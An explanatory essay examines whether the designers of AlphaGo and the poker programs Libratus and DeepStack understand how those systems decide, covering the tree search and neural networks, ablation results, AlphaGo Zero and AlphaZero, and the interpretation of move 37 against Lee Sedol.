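# Whether the designers of AlphaGo and poker programs understand how their systems decide

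## What is claimed about the designers, and what counts as understanding?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Ten months later Libratus, a poker program that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals. It won $1,766,250 in chips over 20 days and 120,000 hands, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Neither team could have won these matches themselves.

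People arguing about the dangers of AI sometimes cite AlphaGo and poker programs as reassuring examples. The strongest version of the argument is that the makers chose every component and can stop the program at any moment to read every number in it. The rules of the game are exact, the goal is a single result at the end, and nothing from the outside world gets in. On this view, people who know all this about a machine understand it, and a machine that its makers understand is safe.

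Nobody seems to have said in exactly these words that the designers of AlphaGo and poker programs understand how their systems decide. That wording is a formulation to test, and people who hold similar views mostly claim less. The best actual statement is in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) by Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Cornell. She "basically" agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". She explains that AlphaGo combined existing methods of learning and search, at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering, and that most of the pieces are familiar to her students. Her claim about where the methods came from seems right, but a person can accept it and still have no idea why AlphaGo preferred one move to another.

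In the documentary *AlphaGo*, the engineer makes the remark as part of a complaint that commentators had started calling the program "he" and "she" without noticing. The engineer adds that it is a simple program and nowhere near full AI. Another speaker in the film comes closer to the strong claim, tracing everything AlphaGo does to people who created the data, the learning algorithm or the search algorithm. That settles who deserves the credit, but not who can explain the result.

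### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every point next to it. If neither player resigns, the game ends when both pass, and whoever controls more territory wins. Eric Jang, a roboticist who recently rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that a player can benefit from losing some stones to gain a better position elsewhere, and that the game is scored only at the end. It is therefore hard to tell from each move who is playing well.

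In Go, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so in principle a computer could find the perfect move by following every possible continuation to its end. Dean's arithmetic shows that there are far too many to follow. With about 250 choices at each of about 150 moves, there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, continuations, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. (Chess offers about 35 choices per turn, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*.) Many different orders of play lead to the same arrangement of stones, so there are far fewer distinct board positions, but the total is still too large to search, at about 10^170 according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

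In poker, each player holds some cards that the others cannot see. In each round of betting, a player has to match the current bet, raise it, or fold, which means giving up the hand and the money already staked. A player with weak cards can therefore win by bluffing, or betting as if the cards were strong so that the others fold. Brown said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that poker players have to guess, unlike players of chess and Go, which are games of perfect information.

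A poker player who always bluffs in the same spots becomes predictable, so strong players vary what they do. A strategy that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Explaining a poker program therefore means explaining why it bluffs, say, three times in ten. A single hand is almost no evidence of whether a decision was sound, since a good or bad decision can win or lose the hand. Even the smallest variant of the game has "a billion billion decision points", according to Michael Bowling, whose group at the University of Alberta built the poker programs Cepheus and DeepStack (Amii, *How AI Changed Poker*, 2021). Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* gives a figure of 10^160 possible moves for the two-player game without a cap on bets, which both Libratus and DeepStack play.

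### How the programs choose

Nobody can write out a table of good moves for games of this size, and rules of thumb do not work well in Go either. Players have many terms for what happens on the board, such as "eyes" and "ladders", but according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, it is very hard to explain those concepts literally enough for a programmer to code them.

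DeepMind used neural networks in AlphaGo. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the weights encode what the network has learned, and no one has chosen any of them by hand.

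A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each available action. AlphaGo has a policy network, which estimates which moves are promising, and a value network, which estimates who is likely to win from a given position. It combines them with tree search, which means looking ahead by trying sequences of moves and comparing the resulting positions. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that the policy network narrows the search to a few likely moves, and the value network makes it unnecessary to follow each line to the end of the game. AlphaGo was trained partly by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The poker programs also use a kind of self-play. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, repeatedly plays the game against itself and shifts toward the actions that would have had better results.

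David Silver and Demis Hassabis, two of the people behind AlphaGo, said in the same announcement that the most significant thing about it was the absence of hand-crafted rules. This makes it harder to defend the claim that the makers chose every component. They chose the shape of the networks, the training method and the search, but training set the weights, which contain most of the program's information about good Go.

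Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits the strong claim much better. OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* reproduces a passage that calls it a "white box". Deep Blue's makers directly programmed it to simulate positions up to 12 moves ahead and assign values to them.

### What the defenders concede

Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, comes closer than Dean to saying that AlphaGo's makers can explain it. He relies on a test for machine creativity from Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci's *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, the output is not a hardware fluke, and the designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it. In *Machines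 with Minds?*, Marks holds that no AI has passed, including AlphaGo, though he grants that its programmers probably did not anticipate its most famous move.

If AlphaGo fails this test, then by the test's own criteria DeepMind could explain the move. Marks offers no such explanation. He argues that AlphaGo was trained to play Go and played Go, and that it would have passed if it had beaten every opponent at Parcheesi without extra programming. But this argument concerns the range of things the program can do. A designer can be quite certain that the next output will be a legal Go move without being able to explain why it will be this particular one.

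Selmer Bringsjord, the test's first author, is more forthcoming in a conversation with Marks, published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He says that in Go the machine learns by a gradual process "that we also can't follow", and he accepts the label "black boxes" for learning systems of this kind. He still denies that AlphaGo is a serious candidate, but on different grounds. He argues that the task is mathematically simple, because perfect play in Go exists and anyone can define it. He is right about that, but AlphaGo only approximates perfect play, and the definition doesn't show how the approximation works or where it goes wrong, as it did in the fourth game of the match, which Lee Sedol won.

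Other versions of the claim have the same weakness. Brendan Dixon, in Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019), gives the DeepMind team all the credit for AlphaGo's originality, but a paragraph later says that nobody can predict the results of any moderately complex program. Halpern does not discuss AlphaGo, but in *No Ghost in the Machine* he defends the general principle, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in 1843, that a computer does only what people know how to order it to do. Yet he admits that "we don't know" what a network trained to recognise cats responds to in a picture, though he expects researchers to find out eventually.

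By contrast, Responsible Intelligent Systems complained in a university blog post, *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (autumn 2017), that whatever knowledge the latest AlphaGo had acquired was entirely implicit and could be accessed only by playing against it. In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) set the research goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go, arguing that people "basically do not" understand the computation in cutting-edge neural networks.

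### Five kinds of knowledge

Much of this disagreement goes away once "understand" has a definite meaning. At least five different things pass under the name.

- Knowledge of the procedure is knowing the code, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect) and the training or solving algorithm. A baker who follows a sourdough recipe to the gram has it, with or without any idea of what the yeast is doing.
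- Knowledge of a run is being able to record and inspect every number computed in reaching one decision. A till receipt provides it for one trip to the shop.
- Knowledge of behaviour is being able to predict what the system will do, including where it will fail. A dog's owner knows that it will bark at the postman and hide from fireworks.
- Knowledge of the mechanism is being able to say, in terms a person can follow, what the learned part computes and why that yields the decision. A bicycle mechanic can say why squeezing the lever stops the wheel.
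- Knowledge of a guarantee is having a proof or measurement that bounds how badly the system can do. An electrician knows that a fuse will cut off an excessive current, whatever appliance someone plugs in.

A system is opaque if people can inspect all its numbers but nobody can explain how it works in terms a person can follow. Being able to inspect every number therefore doesn't show that anyone understands the mechanism. AlphaGo's networks have millions of connections, and the program runs them many times to choose one move. A full record of that computation would be extremely long and would not label what the numbers represent.

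Whether Jang understands AlphaGo depends on whether "understand" means knowing its procedure or its mechanism. He says of his project that, with the help of AI coding tools, a few thousand dollars of rented computing now buys what once took DeepMind a whole research team and millions of dollars. He can write the search rule on a blackboard and explain each term in it, so he knows the procedure about as well as anyone could, and Dean's students know it nearly as well. But by his own account he doesn't know the mechanism, because he says it has always been "very mysterious" to him how a network of ten layers can stand in for such a deep search through the game.

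Designers can know a program's procedure and mechanism without being able to predict its moves. Deep Blue's makers knew both, but they could not have worked out its moves in their heads, since anyone who could do that could have played Kasparov without the computer. Running a second copy of the program predicts every move perfectly, but nobody learns anything from it. People can often predict the outcome, however. In a discussion of chess and Go programs published by the Future of Life Institute, the only explanation left for many moves is that they lead to a win. That explains a little, and sometimes the designers could add to it. During the second game against Lee, a member of the DeepMind team told viewers that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin, so a slack-looking move may be a sign that its estimate of winning is high. This gave viewers who had taken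 such moves for mistakes a reason to expect them.

Poker programs are the clearest case of a guarantee that someone can rely on without being able to say why the program made a particular bet. Amii describes software that calculates an optimal strategy, which may lose any given hand but will at least break even in the long run. One player quoted by The Christian Science Monitor recalled that Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15 bet sizes where people use one or two, some of them in situations where the player had thought they made no sense. DeepMind had no comparable guarantee for AlphaGo. So the designers of both kinds of program understand the procedure, but perhaps only the poker designers also understand their program in the sense of having a guarantee about its results.

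Whether any of these programs is dangerous is a separate question. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that opacity "doesn't matter in the game of go", but that it would matter in a driverless car's autopilot, because an investigator will want to know why the car did what it did. The two networks could be equally opaque, but a bad output from the autopilot can do more harm. Someone who thinks AlphaGo is harmless may think so because its mistakes do little damage, not because its makers understand it. Understanding a system doesn't make it safe either, since chainsaws are dangerous even though their designers understand them very well.

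## Which parts of AlphaGo were written and which were learned?

DeepMind published AlphaGo's design in January 2016, less than two months before the match against Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described a program that had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil.

From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many quick games to the end from a given position, choosing moves partly at random, and counted how often each side won. These simulated games are called rollouts. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that this looked strange to researchers like himself, who were used to the rule that a program must check every move. The method brought Go programs to a strong amateur level. DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks.

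### Imitating people

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the move the human had played.

The network has 13 layers. Each layer passes small filters over the board, most of them covering three by three points. Later layers can combine the results of earlier ones into larger shapes. Every layer but the last has 192 filters, which gives the network nearly four million weights in total. The engineers chose the number and size of the filters, but nothing in the code records what a given filter is for.

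The designers also chose the input, a stack of 48 grids, most of which hold one fact about every point on the board. Some give the colour of the stone there, or how long ago someone played it. Others give the number of liberties, the empty points next to a stone or connected group. Two grids hold the result of a small hand-written search for ladders, a kind of capture that can run across the whole board. All of this follows from the rules with a little calculation, but the designers decided which facts were worth calculating.

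The network's first choice matched the human move in 57% of positions held back from training. The best earlier result was 44.4%. The 57% comes from a larger network that DeepMind didn't use in matches. It had 256 filters per layer, and its output was averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The full program with this network won only 5% of its games against the match version. Each evaluation took more than ten times as long, so the search got through fewer positions. The smaller network used in matches predicted 55.4% of the moves.

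### Learning from self-play

Because the goal was to win rather than to play like a strong amateur, DeepMind copied the network and trained the copy further by self-play, against opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. Moves were scored only by the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so all of a player's moves in a game got the same score, whether they were good or bad. This took about 1.3 million games and one day on 50 graphics processors.

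A copy of AlphaGo's policy network, trained further through self-play, beat the original, which had only learned to predict human moves, in more than 80% of games. The copy also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks that only imitated people had won 11% of their games against Pachi.

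The finished AlphaGo doesn't use this stronger network to suggest moves, because the imitating network worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play pushes the network towards a single best one. That is a sensible guess, but they made it after trying both networks and seeing which worked better. Plaat writes that the field's best-known advances, including AlphaGo, came from experiments and engineering, and that researchers have some intuitions about why the methods work but no comprehensive theory.

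DeepMind used the stronger network to produce training games for the value network. The value network is built much like the policy network, but its output is a single number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win). When the team first trained it on the human games, it memorised their results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team realised that because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, the network could learn to recognise the game without judging the position. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

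The designers diagnosed this fault from two numbers and removed it, which supports the view that they understood their system. But the fault was in the training data, and they could find and fix it without knowing, then or afterwards, which features of a position the network relies on.

AlphaGo's last learned part, the rollout policy, plays the quick games to the end. It scores each candidate move with a weighted sum, not a neural network. The sum covers small patterns of stones around that move and the previous one, along with a few common-sense features that the programmers wrote. The weights come from training on 8 million positions from human games. The rollout policy matches the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it picks a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

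### How the search picks a move

DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search that joins these parts. The tree starts from the current position, and each branch is a move. For every move the program stores a visit count, an average value and a prior, which is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any searching. It then runs simulation after simulation, each in three steps:

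1. From the current position, the program keeps taking the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. The value network estimates the position there, and the rollout policy plays one game from it to the end.
3. The program mixes the two results into one number, and updates the average value and visit count of every move on the path.

Once about 40 simulations have reached a position at the edge, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves that follow. The score in the first step is

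score = average value + c × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here "total visits" means visits to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits so far. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so in the long run the search selects moves by their average value.

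The formula for mixing the two estimates is

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the rollout (+1 or −1), and λ sets the balance between them. DeepMind used 0.5, which gives them equal weight. If the value network outputs 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the position counts as 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3.

When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average evaluation, because a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck. If the two criteria disagree, the match version searches for longer. It resigns when it estimates that its chance of winning is below 10%.

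The search can choose a move that the policy network rated lower. In an invented example with only two serious moves, the policy network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1.

| Simulations so far | Move | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 89 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100 | B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | A | 1,250 | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
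| 10,000 | B | 8,750 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

After 100 simulations, A has nearly all the visits because of its prior. But B has the better average, and its score has just overtaken A's, so the next simulation goes to B. Suppose the search then looks further ahead and finds a strong reply to A, and A's average drops below zero. By 10,000 simulations, B has seven times as many visits as A, and the two scores are equal because A's larger bonus makes up for its lower value. AlphaGo plays B, although the policy network on its own would have picked A nine times in ten.

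A low prior can still keep a move out of the search for a very long time. After 10,000 simulations, a third move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 ÷ 1 = 0.05. If an unvisited move starts with an average value of zero, it scores 0.05 against 0.31 for the others, so the program doesn't search it. With these values, it would get its first visit only after more than 350,000 simulations. It would get one much sooner if the other moves had all turned out badly. The chance of finding an unusual move therefore depends on both its prior and how the obvious moves turn out, which matters for explaining move 37 of the second game against Lee.

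Silver and colleagues published a record of this arithmetic for one move from an informal game against Fan Hui. It shows the value network's estimates, the priors, the share of simulations that each move received and the continuation that AlphaGo expected. Fan Hui played a different reply, and said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. With such a record, anyone can see that AlphaGo played B rather than A in the invented example because simulations that began with A went badly. But the record doesn't explain the networks' outputs, such as why the prior for A was 0.9.

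### How much each part contributes

To measure how much each part contributed, DeepMind played versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against each other and against other programs. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. Each version ran on a single machine with five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
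| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network got their priors from a simpler learned rule. The complete program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network and 99% against the version without rollouts. It also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, the best of which was Crazy Stone, with a rating of 1,929.

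Removing the rollouts weakened AlphaGo more than removing the value network did. This is a little surprising, because the rollouts were the crudest learned part and contained the most hand-written Go knowledge. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The value network approximates how a strong but slow player would finish the game, while a rollout gives an exact score for a game between weak players.

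### Sorting the parts

AlphaGo's designers programmed the rules of Go, the search, the formulas for scoring moves and mixing evaluations, and the rule for choosing which move to play. They also chose the 48 input grids, the pattern types for the rollouts, the shape of the networks and the training procedure. AlphaGo learned the weights of the policy network and the rollout policy from human games, and the weights of the value network from self-play.

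Even the value network depended partly on human games. The network that played its training games started as a copy of the one trained to imitate human players, and that imitating network also chose the opening moves of those games. In the 2016 program, then, self-play refined rather than replaced what AlphaGo had learned from human games.

The claim that AlphaGo's makers chose every component is true of the search, but not of the prior and the average value, the two terms in the score that depend on learned weights.

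### The program that Lee Sedol played

The program that played Lee differed somewhat from the one DeepMind had published. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) lists the main differences. The team trained the value network on fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. They repeated this several times, so that each round of games came from a stronger program. The networks were larger, with 256 filters per layer, and trained for longer. The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the earlier version had used 176 graphics processors.

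The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee used much the same search as the version that beat Fan Hui, but it played far better. In a later DeepMind tournament, the Lee version had a rating of 3,739 and the Fan Hui version 3,144. Under the rating formula, the stronger version would be expected to win about 97 games in 100. An outsider who had studied the 2016 paper closely before the match would have known how this kind of program works, but would still have badly underestimated the one Lee was about to play.

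### Removing the human parts

DeepMind's next published version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The team also removed the rollouts and the hand-made input grids. The new input shows only where the stones are now, where they were over the last few moves, and whose turn it is. One network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. The team also dropped the standard ban on filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

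Training starts from random weights and therefore from random play. For each move the program runs 1,600 simulations and records what share of the visits each move received. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than the network's own move probabilities, p, because they include the results of looking ahead. At the end of the game the program also knows the winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

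(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term is small when the network's estimate v is close to the actual result. The second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better probabilities and produces a better target, and the cycle repeats.

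After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, a little below the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added more than 2,000 points, so AlphaGo Zero's moves depend on it as well as on the network.

The larger version also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that used the same learning method but started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-made inputs. This suggests that the human parts made Master weaker, although the two programs may have differed in other ways, such as the amount of training. In a more careful comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of identical design on human moves alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network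 did, with 54% correct against 49%, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. They concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be playing in a qualitatively different way from people. If so, human Go concepts may be less help in explaining its moves.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (Silver et al.) lists the knowledge that people still supplied: the rules, the scoring, the grid shape of the input and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent. Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, so a computer needs scoring rules that don't depend on agreement. The team also chose the search method and tuned its constants with an automatic procedure.

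Not all of these choices had a strong reason behind them. When a reader asked during an online question session in October 2017 why the input includes eight board positions, David Silver replied that other numbers would probably work well too. The input needs some history because the rules forbid repeating a position, and recent moves also show where the opponent is concentrating. When asked about releasing the code, Silver called it "a prohibitively intricate codebase". This conflicts somewhat with the engineer's remark that AlphaGo was a very simple program. The algorithm fits on a page, but the software that ran it at DeepMind's scale was evidently more complicated.

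### What surprised the designers

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero passed the level of the program that beat Lee. Silver and colleagues call this surprising, since the earlier program had trained for months. AlphaGo Zero also improved steadily, although programs that learn by self-play have a reputation for cycling through the same strategies, or for forgetting how to beat old ones as they learn new ones. They say little about why its training went so smoothly.

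In the question session, Silver credited the stability of training to the search, which improves on the network's play before the network learns from it. Thomas Anthony, who had independently developed a very similar method, had some evidence for this. His team found that training stayed stable even after they removed several other features that might have explained it, such as the slow turnover of training games and the random noise added to the search. Anthony argued that a network without search can learn to exploit a weakness in its own play, while the search tends to find the correct reply first. This was a decent explanation of why training worked, but the experiments supporting it came from Anthony's group rather than Silver's.

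After three hours of training, the program was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then abandoned some of them for variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things that people learn.

A ladder starts when a group has only one liberty left. Its owner adds a stone to escape, the attacker reduces it to one liberty again, and the same exchange repeats diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the group is captured. If it runs into a friendly stone first, the group usually escapes. The Economist points out that novices soon learn to continue the pattern in their heads, and attributes the program's difficulty with ladders to an inability to extrapolate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network has to judge new positions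 in every game.

The 2016 program didn't have to learn ladders in this way, because the programmers had written a ladder search and fed its results to the networks as two grids. When DeepMind removed those grids, the network had to learn for itself something that people had written and could check. It may never learn it completely. For *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a team at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as open-source software and tested it on 100 ladder positions at different stages of training. Its handling of ladders improved, got worse when the team lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and then recovered. Although the program won all 20 of its games against top professionals, it still made mistakes with ladders late in training. Quadrupling the number of simulations reduced these mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

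### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero dropped most of what was still specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied one method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, except for one setting that depends on the typical number of legal moves.

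| Part | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and tree search | Written | Written | Written |
| Input | 48 grids, including liberties and ladders | Stones, recent history and turn | Pieces or stones, recent history, turn and special rules |
| Priors for moves | Learned from human games | Learned from self-play | Learned from self-play |
| Estimates of positions | Learned from self-play that built on human games | Learned from self-play | Learned from self-play |
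| Rollouts | Patterns written, weights learned from human games | None | None |
| Use of board symmetry | Written | Written | None |

The AlphaZero algorithm can learn different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and lost none.

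The designers still had to write the program's goal and the simulator it practised in, so they knew both exactly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes the goal as a score of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Chelsea Finn, a roboticist then at Berkeley, told the magazine that all the successes of this kind had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly.

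The 2016 version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe scores a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Some of the weights were tuned automatically, but every feature has a name that a chess player would recognise, and a programmer who disagrees with a score can trace it to particular features. AlphaZero's designers gave this up when they used a neural network instead. They expected the network to make errors of its own, and they suggest that averaging over many positions in the search tends to cancel them out. That is a reason to trust the search overall, but it doesn't help anyone find the positions the network gets wrong.

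## Could AlphaGo's designers explain move 37?

AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol on 10 March 2016. Move 37 of that game has become the usual example of a program doing something its makers can't explain.

AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone on the side towards the centre. A shoulder hit is meant to hold back the opponent's influence before it grows, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, a Korean newspaper report on the tenth anniversary of the match. Players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made this one on the fifth line, above a white stone on the fourth, a move that normally gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

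Several professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, commentating on DeepMind's English broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered it wrongly. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, Fan Hui recalls his shock and says that people would never play the move because it is "just bad". He adds, "We don't know why." Fan, a professional, was sure of a judgement he couldn't justify, and he later changed his mind.

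Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) repeated a report that the move had made Lee leave his seat, but in the film he is already outside smoking when Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, plays it. Lee came back and thought for more than 12 minutes. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities until this move changed his mind.

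### One in ten thousand

After the game, David Silver, who led the project, had what he calls in the film "a poke around in AlphaGo". He found that the program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. Google's summary of the match also gave this as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now doesn't mention a human and gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which makes it sound as if AlphaGo almost didn't play it or had hardly any confidence in it.

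The figure is the move's prior, which comes from the policy network that learned to imitate people, as Dean points out. AlphaGo's confidence in a move is reflected instead in the move's average value and its share of the visits. The prior counted heavily against move 37. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were empty, so someone picking one at random would have chosen this point about 30 times as often as the network expected a human player to.

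The estimate also depends on whose games the network learned from. KataGo, a later open-source Go program that learned by self-play, gives the same move a probability of about 25% before any search, according to its main developer. AlphaGo's low estimate therefore shows that its network had learned to expect human players to move elsewhere, and is poor evidence that the move was deep or hard to find.

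People have explained move 37 in terms of AlphaGo's search, its networks and the principles of Go. These are answers to different questions, and the designers could answer only some of them.

### What the search explains

Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo chooses the move that is most successful in simulation. This is a real explanation of move 37. The move began with a tiny prior probability, but the simulations that tried it went well. Its high average value led the search to simulate it more often, and it finished with the most visits. The designers could look up each of these steps. They could also watch some of the search live. During the first game, the team's screen showed it reaching 50 or 60 moves ahead.

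How soon the search first tries a move with such a low prior depends on how well the other moves are scoring. In the earlier invented example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 got its first visit only after more than 350,000 simulations, because the best alternatives were scoring about 0.3. If they had been scoring only 0.05, it would have been visited after about 10,000. So AlphaGo may have played move 37 partly because the ordinary moves weren't scoring well.

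Chance may have played a part too. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) looked for randomness in the published design. Training draws positions and opponents at random, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have learned to value moves like this one. The same AlphaGo might also have chosen differently on another run, because the rollouts involve chance. Bailey concludes that the program could easily have played something else. That seems right for a retrained program, but for the one that played Lee it is a guess, which DeepMind could have checked by running the position a hundred times and counting how often the program chose move 37.

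Knowing how the search works would not have helped anyone predict the move. During the game, DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel visited the commentary room and explained to viewers how the networks and the search fit together. He said, accurately, that the policy network picks out the interesting spots. A viewer who understood this would have had less reason to expect move 37, because the network had rated it as very unlikely.

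### What the networks leave open

The search record shows that simulations beginning with move 37 went well, but not why. Each evaluation combined an estimate from the value network with the result of a rollout. Bailey argues that the value network must have been responsible for the high score, since the rollout policy had learned from human games and people don't play such moves. That is possible but not certain, because a rollout starts after the move has been played, and a policy that would never have suggested the move can still win from there.

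But if Bailey is right, the explanation is that a function with millions of weights produced high numbers for the positions that followed. The record doesn't show what about those positions made the numbers high, and the designers haven't explained it in their public statements about the move.

*Nature*'s editors anticipated the problem in an editorial published with AlphaGo's design in January 2016. In the passage that Reason reproduces, they wrote that a human "can hardly check its working" and that the machine becomes an oracle. They were right about the networks but a little too pessimistic about the search, which Silver could check. They also wrote that AlphaGo's moves were "invariably correct", which Lee disproved two months later.

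The designers knew that this part was missing. In the October 2017 question session, a reader who had heard Hassabis name interpretability as a future aim asked whether the networks were still "essentially mysterious black boxes". The reader also asked whether anyone had found, for example, a part of the network that tracks which groups of stones are alive or dead. Silver replied that teams across DeepMind were working on the problem. He mentioned one success, with a different kind of network, but gave no findings about AlphaGo.

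### The reasons that players supplied

Fan Hui came to admire the move. In the film he says that it makes all the stones AlphaGo had already played work together, like a network with links everywhere. Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win about a hundred moves later. He called the move decisive and a display of "incredible foresight".

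The claim about foresight is doubtful if it means that AlphaGo planned how it would eventually use the stone. In the first game, its search had reached 50 or 60 moves ahead, well short of a hundred. More likely, the value network had learned that stones in such places tend to become useful, not how this one would be used. It is also easy to find a purpose for a central stone after its owner has won.

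There is not much evidence that the move decided the game either. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's own match diary, reports that the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. KataGo's estimate of who is winning barely changes around move 37. By its evaluation, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Move 37 was good and unusual, but it probably didn't win the game by itself, so nobody needs to explain how it could have.

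One person who offered up to $100 online for a clear explanation of move 37 set a demanding test. After reading the explanation, someone should be able to look at several similar-looking boards, pick out those where a move of this kind would work, find the right point and say why. A record of AlphaGo's search fails this test because it covers only one board. Fan Hui's account, that the move links stones together, does somewhat better, but many bad moves do that too.

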